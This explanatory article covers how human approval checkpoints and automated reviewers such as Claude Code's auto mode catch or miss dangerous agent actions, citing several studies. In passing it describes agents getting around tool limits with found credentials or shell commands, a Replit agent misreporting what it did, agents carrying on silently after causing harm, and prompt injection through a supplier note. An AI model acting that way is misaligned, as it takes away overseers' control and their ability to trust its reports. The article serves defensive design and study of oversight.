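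Checking each condition separately can fail too. In another of Santos-Grueiro's examples, an owner approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. Someone then edits the ticket, creating version 8. The owner approves the change for version 8 but later withdraws that approval. A harness that checks whether any approval is active will find the first one, and if it then checks whether the owner ever approved version 8, it will find the second. Both checks pass, although no active approval covers the current ticket. Each approval has to name the action and the version it depends on, and the harness has to check that a single active approval matches both.

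An approval can also lapse between the check and the change. Santos-Grueiro combines the check and the change into a single operation, so that neither can happen without the other. If different systems hold the approvals and the data, the approval system issues a single-use permit that expires, and the data system uses it up as it makes the change. In tests with LangChain, this method refused 28 changes that the framework would otherwise have made without valid approval. The tests deliberately altered approvals while calls were pending, so they show that the gap exists but not how often it causes trouble. The extra check took less than a millisecond.

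A team also can't rely on the model to notice that an approval has changed. In Santos-Grueiro's study, all five models usually went ahead when nothing alerted them to the change, even where they could have looked it up.

Approvals should also expire. A final check covers only the facts someone thought to list, and the longer a request waits, the more likely something else has changed. LangChain advises rereading prices, stock levels and policies after a long pause. OpenAI recommends saving a version number with each pending request in case the developers change the model or its tools in the meantime. OpenAI's SDK limits an ordinary approval to one call but also has an "always approve" option for later calls. This option is reasonable for reading a log file but a bad idea for a tool that can run any database command.

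### Credentials that bypass the gate

A checkpoint on a tool covers only the calls that go through that tool. The PocketOS agent sent its request directly to Railway with a token it had found, so a checkpoint on a "delete volume" tool would not have stopped it. For agents doing security work, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends separate limits on files, network access and identity in addition to approval. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) adds that an agent's authority should be narrower than that of the person who delegated it, and should expire.

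In PostgreSQL, a common database system, only a table's owner (or a more powerful account) can add or drop a column, so a credential that lets the migration agent add the new column would also let it drop the old one. The harness should keep the owner's credential and make both changes itself, adding the new column on request and dropping the old one only after approval. The agent needs its own credential to fill in the rows, but permission to update the whole table would let it overwrite every value in the old column, which is as bad as dropping it. PostgreSQL can restrict updates to named columns, so the agent's credential should let it read the old column and write only to the new one. The harness should also hold the credential for the mail service, and the agent should not be able to read the file with the administrator's password.

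### Kinds of checkpoint

A person can approve a whole plan before any work starts. This is the best time to catch a wrong goal or a dangerous order of steps, such as dropping the old column before the new one is full. The reviewer can also spot steps that are harmful in combination. Tallam points out that individually permitted actions can add up to a data leak, which a reviewer who sees one request at a time may miss. But a plan only covers what people expect to happen. The migration plan would not mention the administrator's password, because nobody expected batch 250 to fail.

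A reviewer who approves each action separately sees the real command and its target, and can stop a departure from the plan. This also produces many approval requests. Wang, Li and Tian note that asking Claude Code to reorganise a login system can trigger dozens, and reviewers do not reliably notice the dangerous one.

Most teams therefore require human approval only for exceptions and let routine calls through. In Pan and Hou's system, 20 of the 85 tools require approval. Over four weeks, the system's rules raised the risk level unnecessarily 23 times in 1,247 calls that changed something. That rate is low, but it doesn't measure how many risky calls the rules let through, and reviewers can stop only the calls that the rules flag.

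Some actions justify requiring two approvers, so that one careless person or one stolen login isn't enough to let the action through. Two approvers who each caught 13.6% of wrong actions, the rate in Anthropic's experiment, would together catch about 25% if their mistakes were independent. The real gain is probably smaller, because both read the same request and may both be misled by it. Cloudflare's sample code refuses a second approval from the same user but doesn't stop the person who started the workflow from approving it, which a team would usually want to prevent too.

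Review after the fact is too late to stop the action under review, but it can stop the next one and lead to a repair if the change is still reversible. It suits the 400 batches because an engineer can inspect a sample of filled rows while the old column still exists. The agent must not be able to edit the log, and the reviewer should rely on the log over the agent's own account, which at Replit was wrong about the most important fact.

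### The request to drop the column

Suppose the migration agent has filled the new column, and the company's other programs switched to it a day ago. The old column, `total`, holds each order's value in dollars, and the new one, `total_cents`, holds it in cents. The request could read as follows:

| Item | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Command | `ALTER TABLE orders DROP COLUMN total`, once, on the production orders database |
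| Effect | Deletes the original totals of 40,018,200 orders. Nobody can then recompute `total_cents` from the live table. |
| Reason | Step 3 of 4 in the migration that the billing team started on Monday |
| Checks at 14:00 on Wednesday | Every order has a value in `total_cents`. Where an order has both values, they agree. No program outside this migration has used `total` for 24 hours. |
| Way back | A copy of `total`, saved at 13:30 where the agent cannot reach it. A test restore succeeded. A full restore takes about two hours. |
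| If you refuse | The old column stays and takes up disk space. The customer emails wait. |
| Who can decide | The database engineer on call, after logging in. Nobody on the billing team can approve. |
| Limits | Approval covers this command once and expires at 16:00. It does not cover the emails. The harness cancels it if any check fails before the command runs. |

The harness should use its own queries to fill in the checks and the rollback method. If the model wrote them, the reviewer would be relying on the kind of statement that Replit's agent got wrong.

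The first check is awkward to repeat, because scanning 40 million rows takes time and a new order without a value in `total_cents` could arrive during the scan. A database rule that forbids empty values in that column keeps the result true while the request waits. But the database will then reject orders from any forgotten program that still fills in only the old column, so the team should add the rule well before it asks for approval.

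The reviewer also needs the full command, because a summary such as "drop the old column" could leave out the word `CASCADE`. As written, the command fails in PostgreSQL if a saved report query still depends on `total`. Adding `CASCADE` to the end would make PostgreSQL delete that query as well as the column.

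## When people catch dangerous actions and when they do not

An engineer asked to approve dropping the old column can protect the orders table only by refusing when something is wrong. Approval therefore makes an action safe only if the engineer can see what the action will do, understands it, is paying attention at that moment and is willing to say no.

The chance of catching a dangerous action is the product of these four chances, provided each is calculated for cases where the earlier steps succeeded. At 80% each, the reviewer catches only 41% of dangerous actions, so a checkpoint can perform badly even when each part works fairly well. At 61% each, the reviewer catches about 14%, and perfecting one of the four would raise that only to about 23%.

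### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic published a test of the whole chain in August 2026. It paid 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to take part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

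The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, a model that checks each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The two sets of decisions overlapped as follows:

| | Person refused | Person approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

People refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, about 5%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the expected number would have been about 16. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, so having a person review the commands it allowed would have added little in this test.

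The share of testers who refused a dangerous command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Fatigue probably explains part of the fall, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

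The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and someone whose own database was at risk might look harder. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and people tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated. Both factors should have raised the catch rate. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for this test (the share of harmless actions that a reviewer blocks), which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones.

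Anthropic published the result to support making automatic review the default in Claude Code, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome. Willison points out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. The experiment's flaws can't easily explain the gap between 13.6% for people and 89% for the classifier. But the 13.6% comes from people clicking through prompts on a project that isn't theirs, and an engineer who receives one request a week could do much better.

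Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. Under automatic review, 2.4% did. Users chose their own mode, and those doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval, so the difference is weak evidence about which mode is safer. The results more strongly suggest that serious mistakes get past manual approval in real projects as well as in tests.

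### What the request shows

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 158, an agent had done confirmed harm, such as deleting a home directory. The others demonstrated an attack or described a weakness. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, so nobody saw a request. In 31, someone may have looked, but the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. A few reports fell into both groups.

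These prompts were uninformative because they showed the command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, `cargo build` is a routine command that builds a program, but if one of the program's components is malicious, it can also read the user's private login key and change their settings. The prompt is identical in both cases, so reading it carefully doesn't help. Wang, Li and Tian found that most approval prompts in production systems are a single line containing the raw command. More informative displays exist, such as a before-and-after comparison of a file, but products mostly use them for file edits and whole plans.

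Nobody files a public report about a bad command they refused, so the 290 reports can't show how often review works. They do give an idea of how serious failures can be. Zhong and colleagues could tell whether recovery was possible in some of the reports of actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Of these, 40% involved a permanent loss and another 29% took the user substantial effort to repair. In 68% of the cases where they could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened, so a reviewer who approves the wrong command can't count on the agent to report the problem afterwards.

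*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from November 2026 that tested how much a better approval request helps. Eighty volunteers approved or denied actions that an agent proposed. Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half the proposed actions broke a restriction that the user had set at the start.

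In one scenario, the user tells the agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent reads a supplier's note with hidden instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary. A reviewer can spot the problem only by connecting the file to an earlier step and to the user's restriction.

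The simplest screen showed a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the tool call. The third also included the user's original restriction and a chronological log of all the agent's earlier actions. The fourth had the same facts as the third but organized them around the action's consequence. It showed the restriction word for word, followed by an explanation that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, with links to the supporting steps.

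| Screen | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Restriction and consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and it is unclear whether arranging those facts around the consequence also helps. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the fourth screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the third. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the data are compatible with no benefit. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each screen.

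The fourth screen is still the better choice, because people decided faster with it and its estimated effect is in the desired direction. But the consequence it states has to be correct. Hossain and colleagues generated their statements from a trusted record of the agent's tool calls and warn that a confident but wrong statement could mislead the reviewer, though they did not test this.

These results would look different in ordinary work, where dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in 500 is dangerous and reviewers behave as they did with the fourth screen. Over 500 requests, they would have about a 76% chance of catching the dangerous one, but they would also refuse about 71 harmless ones. Few teams would tolerate that for long, so reviewers would probably start to approve more readily and miss more of the dangerous requests.

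### Whether the reviewer understands it

More detail can also leave people with a false sense of having checked. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, the agent listed its steps as it worked and people could correct it. When the task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart, although the cart held only two.

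The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than they had been without the display. The study had only 12 participants, so it may have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy. The rise in misplaced confidence is more worrying, because a reviewer who feels sure has little reason to check again. People in these studies who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

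*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found the same confidence among people reviewing code. Each of the 36 participants had an agent write code for six short programming tasks. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect, such as an error in an unusual case. The instructions had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

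People fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time went on making the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that slower reading finds more defects. Still, a team that wants to know whether its reviewers are actually checking the code would learn more from their review times than from their confidence ratings.

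More skilled programmers also fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. An approver for the migration agent should therefore know databases well, even if they have used the agent before.

Companies sometimes try to make changes safer by requiring approval from a manager or review board outside the team. DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery, has studied this practice through surveys. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim reported that outside approval was correlated with slower releases and slower recovery from failures, but not with the share of changes that failed. DORA's 2019 *State of DevOps* report also found no evidence that a more formal approval process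 was associated with fewer failures.

These are correlations, and some companies may have set up review boards because their systems were already fragile. The surveys also predate today's agents. But the result makes sense if outside approvers know too little about a change to spot its problems. The database engineer who decides about the old column is also outside the billing team, but is qualified to decide because they know what depends on the orders table, which a senior manager probably wouldn't.

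### Whether the reviewer is paying attention

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click without reading. The approval rate alone is weak evidence for that, because most prompts concern harmless commands. If one action in 500 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of prompts.

The settings people choose are more telling. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. In *Options, Not Clicks*, a May 2026 usability study with only 16 participants, 13 chose "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away, and only three said they read prompts carefully.

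This is approval fatigue, the loss of attention from being asked to approve many mostly harmless actions. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that constant prompts defeat the purpose of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". People tend to overstate their diligence, so the true share of careful readers is probably below 47.7%.

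Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations without looking for other evidence. Psychologists and engineers described it long before language models. Dissanayake and colleagues trace the concern back to Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", the observation that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in when something fails. Later research found that people monitor a system less closely when it is usually reliable. If that holds for agents, reviewers will pay less attention to an agent that rarely errs than to one that errs often, and will be less prepared when it makes a serious mistake.

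Hossain and colleagues cite similar findings from research on security warnings. Few phone users paid attention to or understood permission screens, and people accepted consent pop-ups out of habit because they resembled familiar ones. But a large study of browser warnings, which they also cite, found that the effect of a warning depended strongly on its design, so a checkpoint that looks different from a routine prompt has a better chance of being noticed.

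Code review lets researchers follow the same people over months. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, an agent can submit a pull request, a proposed change that a person reviews before it becomes part of a project. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of pull requests written by people in the same projects fell over a similar period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

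Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than earned trust in the agents, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most were also those whose comments fell most. But reviewers have less to comment on when they approve a change than when they reject it, which weakens the argument. The agents also received updates during the study, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. The data therefore fit improving agents almost as well as declining attention.

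Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to keep people alert. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more carelessly. Developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported less scrutiny for six of the seven types of action.

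Developers who reviewed code carefully weren't clearly more careful with actions either. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. A deleted table or a leaked password may leave no trace in the code, so a company can't assume that its most careful code reviewers will also protect its production systems. But developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of old and new code less often approved destructive commands, production changes, and access to secrets or sensitive data without close review. The comparison may give them something concrete to check, or careful people may like to use one.

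A recent failure seems to sharpen attention, but perhaps only briefly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, though the gap persisted after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. If the effect holds up, the days after an incident are a poor time to judge how well a team usually reviews.

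The share of actions that are dangerous may matter as much as the number of requests people see. In Hossain and colleagues' study, where half the actions were unsafe, people caught 45% of them even with the plainest screen. In scalex.dev's browser game, where about a third of the commands were threats, players caught about two thirds of them. In Anthropic's experiment, where each session contained one dangerous command, people caught 13.6% of these commands. The tasks differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. It fits the idea that people look harder when they expect to find something, and in production they almost never expect to.

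### Whether the reviewer is willing to refuse

The same Claude Code users who refuse 3% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, so they are clearly willing to say no. A plan is in ordinary language and describes work that the user has opinions about. Rejecting it early also causes little disruption, while refusing a command halfway through a job may leave the job stuck. But many of those rejections probably concern taste or design, such as a preference for a simpler solution. The 39% rate shows that people engage with plans, but it is weak evidence of how often they catch a dangerous one.

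Yan's study of permission rules tested what people do when an agent asks for something it doesn't need. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven were overreach, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet or reading private messages. One group decided on each action. A second group decided only on the actions that a model passed to them. A third group set standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence.

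| How permission worked | Participants | Overreach actions blocked | Overreach approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides every action | 34 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model decides which actions to pass on | 44 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Standing rules | 35 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

People with standing rules had the weakest protection against overreach actions. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference from approving every action remained statistically significant, but the difference from the model did not. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves during the day. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 by hand, and "allow" rules had let through only 15.

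The model in the middle group sent all seven overreach actions to people for review, but people still approved 46.1% of them. Better detection can't help much if reviewers approve about half of the overreach actions they see.

These approvals may not have been mistakes. A user has the right to extend a task, and 88% of those who approved every action individually let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which seems more helpful than dangerous. A better test is to compare people's approvals with their stated preferences. Before the simulated day began, participants answered questions about some of the same actions. People with standing rules were later asked about 56 overreach actions that they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

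Yan can't explain why people with standing rules approved so much more readily. They may have felt that writing the rules had already dealt with the risk. They were also the only group that didn't see every overreach action, because an "allow" or "never" rule decided some in advance. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, which is further evidence that a reviewer's impression is a poor measure of protection. Since nobody's real money or messages were at stake, people may also have approved more freely than they would at home.

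The clearest lesson for production work is that the "ask" setting only postpones the choice between "allow" and "never" until the agent is waiting and the task is half done.

A refusal also has to keep the agent from doing the same thing another way. In 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, agents could use shell commands to get around limits on their other tools. For example, an agent that couldn't read a file with its file-reading tool could print the contents from the command line. An agent may do this without being hostile, if it treats the refusal as an obstacle to one method and looks for another, much as the PocketOS agent did with its credential.

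Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that permission systems let people reject either a single action or the whole approach. Suppose the engineer refuses to drop the old column because the finance team still needs the original totals. An agent that thinks the refusal applies only to that command might try to copy the table without the column and delete the original. The refusal should apply to any action that would lose the original totals, and the agent's credential should not permit those actions.

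### When approval works

People are most likely to catch a dangerous action when approval requests are rare. The migration agent sends two, one for dropping the column and one for the mailing. If the harness asked about every step, the request to drop the column would be the 402nd, after the new column and 400 batches. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers had fallen to about 5% long before that point. Removing the 401 routine requests reduces safety only slightly, since the team can undo those steps while the old column exists, and it makes the other two requests stand out.

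The request has to show what will change and which restriction applies, using facts from the harness, not the agent. It should go to someone who knows the system and has time to check. In the four-screen study, a typical decision took more than half a minute with the two screens that showed the most information, and those requests were simpler than a database migration. An approver who answers in three seconds has not read the request. Someone with a meeting in five minutes may not read it either, and should be able to pass it to a colleague.

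Refusing should be easy, as it is for the old column, where saying no only takes up some disk space and delays the emails. Approvers behave differently when a refusal means a missed deadline or an awkward conversation with the billing team, so it helps to schedule the work with enough slack that nobody needs an answer the same day.

Reviewers using the best of the four screens still let through 24.2% of unsafe actions, even though they had every reason to expect them, so the migration team still needs its saved copy of the old column. The evidence against routine prompts does not justify removing people from the decisions that matter most. Anthropic, which has the strongest figures against manual review, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

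A company can measure whether its checkpoints work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that if people approve requests as a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the company's policy states. It proposes recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject requests. It also proposes planting requests with important errors and blocking them from being carried out even if a reviewer approves them. Yu and colleagues suggest flagging long runs of approvals from one reviewer. Planted requests are the better test, because a careful reviewer of a reliable agent will also produce long runs of approvals.

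For the migration team, a planted request might ask to drop the old column while 2% of orders still have no value in the new one. The request should look like any other, and the tests should continue for months, since reviewers may be unusually alert just after they learn that the tests exist. A few results are not enough to estimate the catch rate reliably. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted requests, the observed rate is 90%, but the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 68% to 99%. A result of 3 out of 20 is easier to interpret, because the top of its interval is below 40%.

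## Automated review before or instead of a person

A team that wants people to review only a few approval requests needs another way to judge the rest. Fixed rules can handle the clear cases, but not those that depend on what the user meant, such as whether to delete a particular set of files. A second model can check the agent's command against the user's instructions and decide whether to allow it, refuse it or pass it to a person.

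Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented reviewer of this kind. Anthropic described it as optional in March 2026, but according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions now start in it on every plan.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists the checks in order, and the first one that applies determines the outcome. The user's deny, ask and allow rules come first, although auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to let a program run any code. The next check is a safe list, under which tools that only read or search run without review. Most edits to files in the project folder also skip review, because the user can inspect them later. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services go to the classifier.

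The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the filter blocks an action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons through the case before deciding. This second stage receives only blocked actions, so it can overturn a block but cannot stop an action the filter has passed.

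The harness shows the classifier the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's tool calls. It strips out the agent's own commentary, because an agent could use it to persuade the classifier, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It also strips out the results of tool calls, to guard against prompt injection. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent if they look suspicious. When Anthropic tried letting the classifier read everything, it did worse on cases of overreach. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

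The drawback is that the classifier can't check many facts. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent got that ID from a query or made it up. In the migration, it would not see a query result showing that the new column is incomplete, so the harness must still check for that.

The agent receives a refusal as the result of its call, with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. In the March design, the agent also received the reason. Most sessions now return only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", which doesn't explain what was wrong.

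Auto mode pauses and asks a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If the classifier wrongly refused 0.4% of harmless actions independently, it would refuse three in a row about once in 16 million tries. Three consecutive refusals therefore suggest that the agent keeps attempting something it shouldn't do, or that the classifier lacks a fact about the company's systems. Anthropic considers the missing fact the usual cause. Any allowed action resets the count of three, so the limit of 20 is meant to catch an agent that mixes forbidden actions with permitted ones. If nobody was available to ask, the March version ended the run, but according to the current documentation, the agent keeps working without the refused action.

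### What the slower look costs

Anthropic published error rates for each stage in March 2026. The test cases were real, harmless tool calls by its employees, cases of overreach from real sessions, and artificial examples of data leaks that the company generated.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 calls) | Overreach missed (52 cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
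| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Of 10,000 harmless actions, the fast filter alone would block 850. Adding the slower second stage would reduce that to 40, but this stage also clears some dangerous actions that the filter had caught.

A false alarm usually makes the agent retry once. Suppose a retry costs $1 in computing and delay, and one action in 500 is dangerous, so that 10,000 harmless actions come with about 20 dangerous ones. Letting the slower review overrule the filter then saves $810 by avoiding 810 retries, but it lets through about 3.4 dangerous actions instead of 1.3. That is worthwhile if the additional dangerous actions would lose less than about $390 each on average, which rules out actions like dropping a production column. A team that builds its own reviewer could let the slower review overrule the filter on routine commands, and send a person anything the filter flags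 on a production database.

The 17% is a rough figure, based on about nine of 52 cases, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 30%. The test includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later. It therefore omits overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch. Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model and added many rules, so the current rates may be higher or lower.

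### When the user's consent is vague

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission for a force-push, or treat approval of one action as permission for a similar one later. The user had agreed to something, but not to everything the action would do. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

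According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, a user's message should override most blocks only if it directly describes the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but "clean up the repo" is too general. No request overrides the strictest rules, such as the one against sending private data outside the company.

"Get the orders table finished tonight" would give the migration agent vague consent. It covers filling the remaining batches but not logging in with an administrator's password, although that would serve the same goal and a hurried reader might allow it.

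Reviewers will often meet this problem, because agents tend to act on vague requests instead of asking. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on 2,208 versions of routine operations requests, with no reviewer in place. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or did more than the task needed. Hints that a mistake would be far-reaching barely made the agents less likely to act.

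### Independent tests

AmPermBench is a set of 128 operations tasks built around this weakness. In each task, the user's goal is clear, but the request leaves open which targets the agent may touch or how much risk is acceptable. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran auto mode on these tasks and labelled 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's authority.

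Part of the problem was that 36.8% of the 253 actions never reached the classifier, because they were edits to files in the project folder. When the expected clean-up command was missing, agents edited the files that recorded what existed, which had much the same effect. A safe list that treats file edits as harmless is unsafe when a file controls something outside the project. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did review and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

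In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the reviewers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code on the same tasks. They then added one sentence to each request specifying which targets the agent was allowed to touch, and had the reviewers judge the same recorded actions again.

| Reviewer | Unauthorised actions approved | Authorised actions blocked | Approved after limits were stated | Blocked after limits were stated |
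|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% (13 of 24) | 37% | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 93% (78 of 84) | 10% | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% (28 of 35) | 31% | 20% | 2% |

In the first two columns, the reviewers were close to useless as a control, because none of the three blocked unauthorised actions significantly more often than authorised ones. The table doesn't reliably rank the reviewers, though, because each judged its own agent's actions, and Claude Code's reviewer approved between 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions when the test was repeated.

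These results are far from Anthropic's 17%, but the two tests measure different things. For 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions, the rule that made them unauthorised appeared in neither the request nor any tool output. In one task the user asks for old files from a range of tickets to be deleted, and the answer key permits deleting only that user's own files. A reviewer could not know about this restriction, but by Anthropic's standard it should still have refused, because anything the agent chooses for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. AmPermBench is therefore a fair test of what happens when a request is vague, but it doesn't give a good estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

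A stronger reviewing model didn't help. Misses by Codex's reviewer rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and misses by Qwen Code's rose from 25 to 26 out of 35. Misses by Claude Code's reviewer fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to do the second-stage review, which the harness treats as a block. Claude Code's reviewer also blocked far more harmless actions with the stronger model.

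Stating the limits helped much more than changing the model. When the agents reran the full tasks with the limits added in a sentence, none proposed an unauthorised action in 384 runs. However, Yang and colleagues took these sentences from the answer key, so the limits were complete and correct, whereas a real user will forget some.

Reviewers in the experiment also missed more unauthorised actions when they couldn't see tool results. With the limits stated, ten model settings together missed 9% without tool results and 2% with them. For example, a command to cancel job 4182 doesn't show whose job it is, but the result of an earlier query may. Yang and colleagues planted no malicious text in what the reviewers read, so their result doesn't refute Anthropic's reason for hiding tool results. A harness could get some of both benefits by looking up the job's owner itself and passing only that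 fact to the reviewer.

Codex already lets its reviewer see tool results. Its agent works in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks it can reach, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* applies only when the agent asks to step outside. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. The reviewer refused seven of them, and the agent found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

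The same reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial overreach cases in OpenAI's own test, compared with 7% in the independent one. OpenAI's cases involved data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations, which tend to look dangerous, while the AmPermBench actions are mostly ordinary commands aimed at the wrong target. Both companies have also tested their reviewers with deliberate attacks, found weaknesses and worked to fix them.

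Yang and colleagues found a more avoidable fault in Codex's reviewer, which rates authorisation and risk separately. In one run with the limits stated, it correctly rated 76 of the 84 unauthorised actions as poorly authorised. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the effect was small or reversible. The reviewer should refuse any action that crosses a limit the user has stated, whatever the risk.

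### The comparison of real sessions

In the flagged real sessions that Anthropic graded, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested was more common under manual approval (6.3%) than under auto mode (2.4%). Manual approval had the higher rate at every level of severity tested.

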